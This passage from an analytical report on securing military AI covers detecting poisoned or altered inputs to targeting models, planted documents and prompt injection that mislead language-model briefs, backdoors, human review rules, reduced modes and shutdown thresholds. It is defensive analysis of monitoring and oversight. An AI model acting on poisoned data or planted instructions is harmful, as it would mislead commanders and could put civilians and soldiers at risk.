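| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 4.95 | 500 | 1% |

The right setting varies by image. Staff could use the most sensitive setting for images that support planned strikes and the strict setting for the rest. If only 100 of the 10,000 images support planned strikes, the most sensitive setting would raise about five false alarms on those, which staff could check in under an hour.

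Published detection rates often leave out the false-alarm rate, which matters most here. The Army's network-monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity at a rate of roughly 90 percent, an Army official said in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That figure is for network intrusions rather than altered images, and without the false-alarm rate nobody can work out how many of the platform's alarms are real.

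### Test inputs, disagreement, drift and spot checks

Staff can also slip inputs with known answers into the stream. Suppose they add 50 labelled images a day to a model that normally gets 90 percent of such images right, and investigate whenever it gets 40 or fewer right. If a poisoned update or a damaged sensor feed cuts its accuracy to 70 percent, they will notice on 96 percent of days. When the model is working normally, they will get a false alarm about once every 41 days. But the test won't detect an intruder who alters only five chosen images. The test images have to look real to the model, but they also need a hidden marker so that staff can keep them off live target lists, where an imaginary launcher could get people killed.

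Disagreement between independent models or sensors can reveal an attack on particular inputs, but the signal is noisy. Two models that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on about 950 of 10,000 images on an ordinary day. Five altered images would add at most five disagreements, while the daily total normally varies by about 29. Staff would do better to examine every disagreement about a planned strike than to watch the daily total. If the models share training data or the sensors share a feed, they may also make the same mistake and not disagree.

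Drift statistics compare today's inputs or outputs with those of a normal period. Suppose a model usually labels 200 of each day's 10,000 images as launchers, give or take 14. If an enemy sets out 100 convincing decoys, the count rises to 300, far outside the usual range, but if the enemy hides five launchers, it falls only to 195, well within it. Snow, a new camera or a real enemy offensive can also move the numbers, so staff can tell from drift that something has changed, but not why. An attacker who makes small changes every week may even shift what staff regard as normal.

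Random spot checks work best against long campaigns. A daily sample of 100 images has only a 5 percent chance of including one of the five altered images, but the chance rises to 78 percent if the attack continues for a month. Spot checks can also turn up hidden launchers and outdated records.

Army Cyber Command already has people check its AI agents' work daily and retrain the agents when necessary, its commander said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. The command is training the agents to operate and defend its networks, and gives them more freedom as they show that they can handle it. In October 2026, a human was still in the loop for all of their work.

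### When a state can't tell attack from malfunction

Detection gets harder when governments have to decide how to respond. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the UK Foreign Office, examines how attacks on AI could affect relations between states. It uses five scenarios about AI systems in armed forces or critical national infrastructure, such as power and communications.

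AI models fail often enough without enemy interference that it can be hard to tell a failure from an attack. RAND concludes that this ambiguity and the difficulty of tracing an attacker can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. The problem is probably worst in a crisis, when unfamiliar data makes models more prone to errors and an enemy has the most reason to interfere. Non-state groups can also obtain the attack techniques, which adds to the list of suspects.

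The most dangerous case in RAND's findings is entanglement, in which the same satellites, sensors or communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If one country corrupts a satellite feed to hide its tanks, a rival that also uses the feed to watch for nuclear missiles may conclude that somebody is blinding it before a nuclear strike. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that software outside the nuclear system, such as recognition models in Project Maven or language models used to analyse a mission, can amplify other inputs that shape nuclear decisions. Keeping AI away from the launch order would not remove this risk.

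RAND also warns that attacks on AI may favour the attacker over the defender. In a different study, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, RAND expects AI to help cyber defenders in the long term and make battle networks more resilient, although attackers will still get in sometimes. Both views could be right, because a network that is well defended against intrusion still carries pictures of decoys and text from planted websites.

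For the British government and its allies, RAND recommends the following:

- Put attacks on AI on the agenda of international talks about military AI.
- Share information with allies about threats, incidents and new techniques.
- Review significant attacks afterwards to find their causes and effects.
- Build expertise in foreign policy and defence as well as among technical specialists.
- Make military AI, nuclear command and critical infrastructure more robust, with recovery plans and fallback options.
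- Agree red lines, possible responses and channels for talking to rivals.

These recommendations are based on scenarios rather than a record of real attacks, so we can't tell from them how likely any of the dangers is. The channels to rivals look the most worthwhile, because a government could use them to ask about a strange failure before it knows the cause. The advice on reviews should be widened to cover every serious failure, because a government that reviews only incidents it knows to be attacks will miss those it has mistaken for malfunctions.

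### The dispute over rules and speed

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, took its present form in 2023. It requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the directive doesn't cover software that finds and ranks targets for a person to approve. They think the omission comes from a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgement intact. By the time a person sees a ranked list, the software has already shaped the decision, and the person may have no time to verify the list.

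Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose four remedies. They would extend the directive to require that one named person answer for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target, that people review each target at every stage, and that lawyers review the software as a means of warfare. They would direct research money to testing and security, including realistic simulated ranges where evaluators can put systems under time pressure. The Pentagon would buy only systems that meet reliability standards and can be monitored, for instance through readable records of a model's reasoning. Finally, operators, commanders and technicians would learn how the systems fail.

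The review requirement would take the most time. The US targeting cycle has six phases. If staff spend five minutes on each target in each phase, 1,000 targets take 500 hours of work, or 25 hours for a cell of 20 people. That is feasible for the opening strikes of a war planned weeks ahead, but impossible at the rate the Army wants, a thousand decisions in an hour.

The Pentagon has put speed first. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, issued a strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the strategy as part of an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. The strategy sets up seven leading projects, including GenAI.mil, each with one accountable leader and an aggressive timetable. AFCEA, an association for military communications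 and electronics, reports that the projects are to work by rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning and improvement".

One reason for the hurry is the fear of falling behind. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, which states that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Pentagon officials told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Officials have also argued that the department used too little AI in the past, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

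Learning from failure is a good argument for fast deployment when failures are visible. If a program loses supply requests, people will complain within a day. But nobody will complain when a model overlooks launchers because of a poisoned image set, or when an outdated entry puts a school on a target list. In these cases, fast deployment may spread the fault without anyone learning from it. The case for caution is also incomplete, since Rosen and Anderson-Samways don't estimate how many soldiers or civilians might die because a useful system arrived late.

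The two sides are closer on paper than their language suggests. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, described in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, also requires security tests and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. That order is about autonomous weapons, though, so an update could meet it without mentioning decision-support systems. The two sides still disagree about whether a failed test can stop a system from going into service.

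The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study conducted with NATO's chief scientist's office, takes a third view, finding that military AI has no fundamentally new kinds of weakness compared with existing cyber risks. But the consequences are larger, because interference with data, models or computers can affect NATO's ability to see and decide under pressure. If the weaknesses are not new in kind, armed forces could extend their existing security practices and would have less need for separate rules.

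The Minab strike supports this view, since the error was in an ordinary database. Prompt injection fits the view less well, because attackers don't need a break-in that staff could detect, and developers have no reliable patch. AI systems need old security practices, but those practices don't cover this kind of attack.

### Working without the system

A command will at some point have to work without some of its software. It can fall back on manual procedures, but it no longer has as many people to carry them out. If 20 people with Maven can match more than 2,000 without it, a cell that loses Maven has about 1 percent of the staff the old methods needed. A realistic plan specifies which few targets, routes or supply requests those 20 people will handle by hand. They also need unannounced drills with the software off, and somebody should record how long the work takes and how many mistakes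 they make.

Often a command can turn off one part and keep the rest. The following scheme is an example of such reduced modes.

| What staff suspect | What they turn off | What they use instead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted document has misled a brief | The language model | The original reports | Hours of reading |
| The recognition model misses or invents vehicles | Automatic labels | Unlabelled images and radar | Analysts see only a small share |
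| Someone has altered target records | The live database | The last clean copy, with a recent image for each strike | Recent entries are missing |
| An intruder controls the network | The whole system | Radio, paper maps and local lists | Most of the speed |

A platform can fall back to a reduced mode only if engineers build its parts to run separately. If the map won't load without the recognition model, the platform has no reduced mode. Staff also need a clean copy of the data from before the intrusion, stored where the intruder can't reach it.

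Someone on duty must have the authority to turn a part off without waiting for permission. Let *p* be the probability that the system is compromised, *H* the harm from continuing to use a compromised system, and *S* the cost of shutting down a sound one. Turning it off is the better choice when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*S*, or

*p* > *S* / (*H* + *S*)

If leaving a compromised system running would do nine times as much harm as shutting down a sound one, the officer should shut it down once the probability of an attack passes 10 percent, long before anyone can prove one. Officers who fear blame for a needless shutdown will wait longer, so commanders should set the threshold beforehand and defend those who follow it.

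An enemy who knows the threshold can exploit it by staging a few obvious intrusions, which might lead a headquarters to shut down a system that works well, just as decoys can lead analysts to ignore a good detector. Reduced modes limit this danger because they make a false alarm less disruptive. So does a fast way to bring the system back, for example by rerunning the known test inputs.

The June memorandum also directs agencies to write contracts so that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they rely on. This protects commanders from a supplier that changes its mind in the middle of a war. But it would also stop a supplier from turning off its own model after discovering a backdoor in it, so the supplier needs a quick way to warn every unit that uses the model.

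Once the system is running again, investigators have to find out which decisions relied on bad data. They need the inputs, the model version, any warnings and the name of whoever approved each result, so the system should store these automatically where an intruder can't edit them. Source links like those proposed after the cargo ship incident would let investigators recall every report built on an altered record. Without this information, an army may repair the model but keep using conclusions it produced while compromised.

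### Whether delegation makes command fragile

Some critics think the underlying problem is how much armed forces delegate to software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. Human judgment would then become a weaker fallback every year, even if the written plan stayed the same. Dependence on AI also gives an enemy more to gain from an attack. Homeland Security Newswire lists the networks, data centres and undersea cables that AI needs among the likely targets in a war. According to RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), much of that infrastructure belongs to civilian companies and is outside the armed forces' direct control.

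Delegation can also make a force more robust. Developers are adding AI to SABER's drone so that it can finish its mission by itself if an enemy jams the radio link to its human pilot. The red team then tries to mislead the AI. The drone now relies on its own perception instead of the radio link, which is an improvement only if its perception is harder for the enemy to attack.

Armies have long delegated decisions to people for the same reason. Under mission command, a senior officer states the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it, so that units can keep fighting when they lose contact with headquarters. According to the RAND study of four competitions, this mixture of central and local control is likely to remain desirable as AI spreads.

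Delegating to software differs from delegating to officers because headquarters that rely on copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake at the same time, which officers who judge independently seldom do. An army could recover some of that independence by giving its headquarters different models and local data, and by requiring some headquarters to make their own assessment before consulting the model. It would then need more staff, make decisions more slowly, and have to test several models instead of one.
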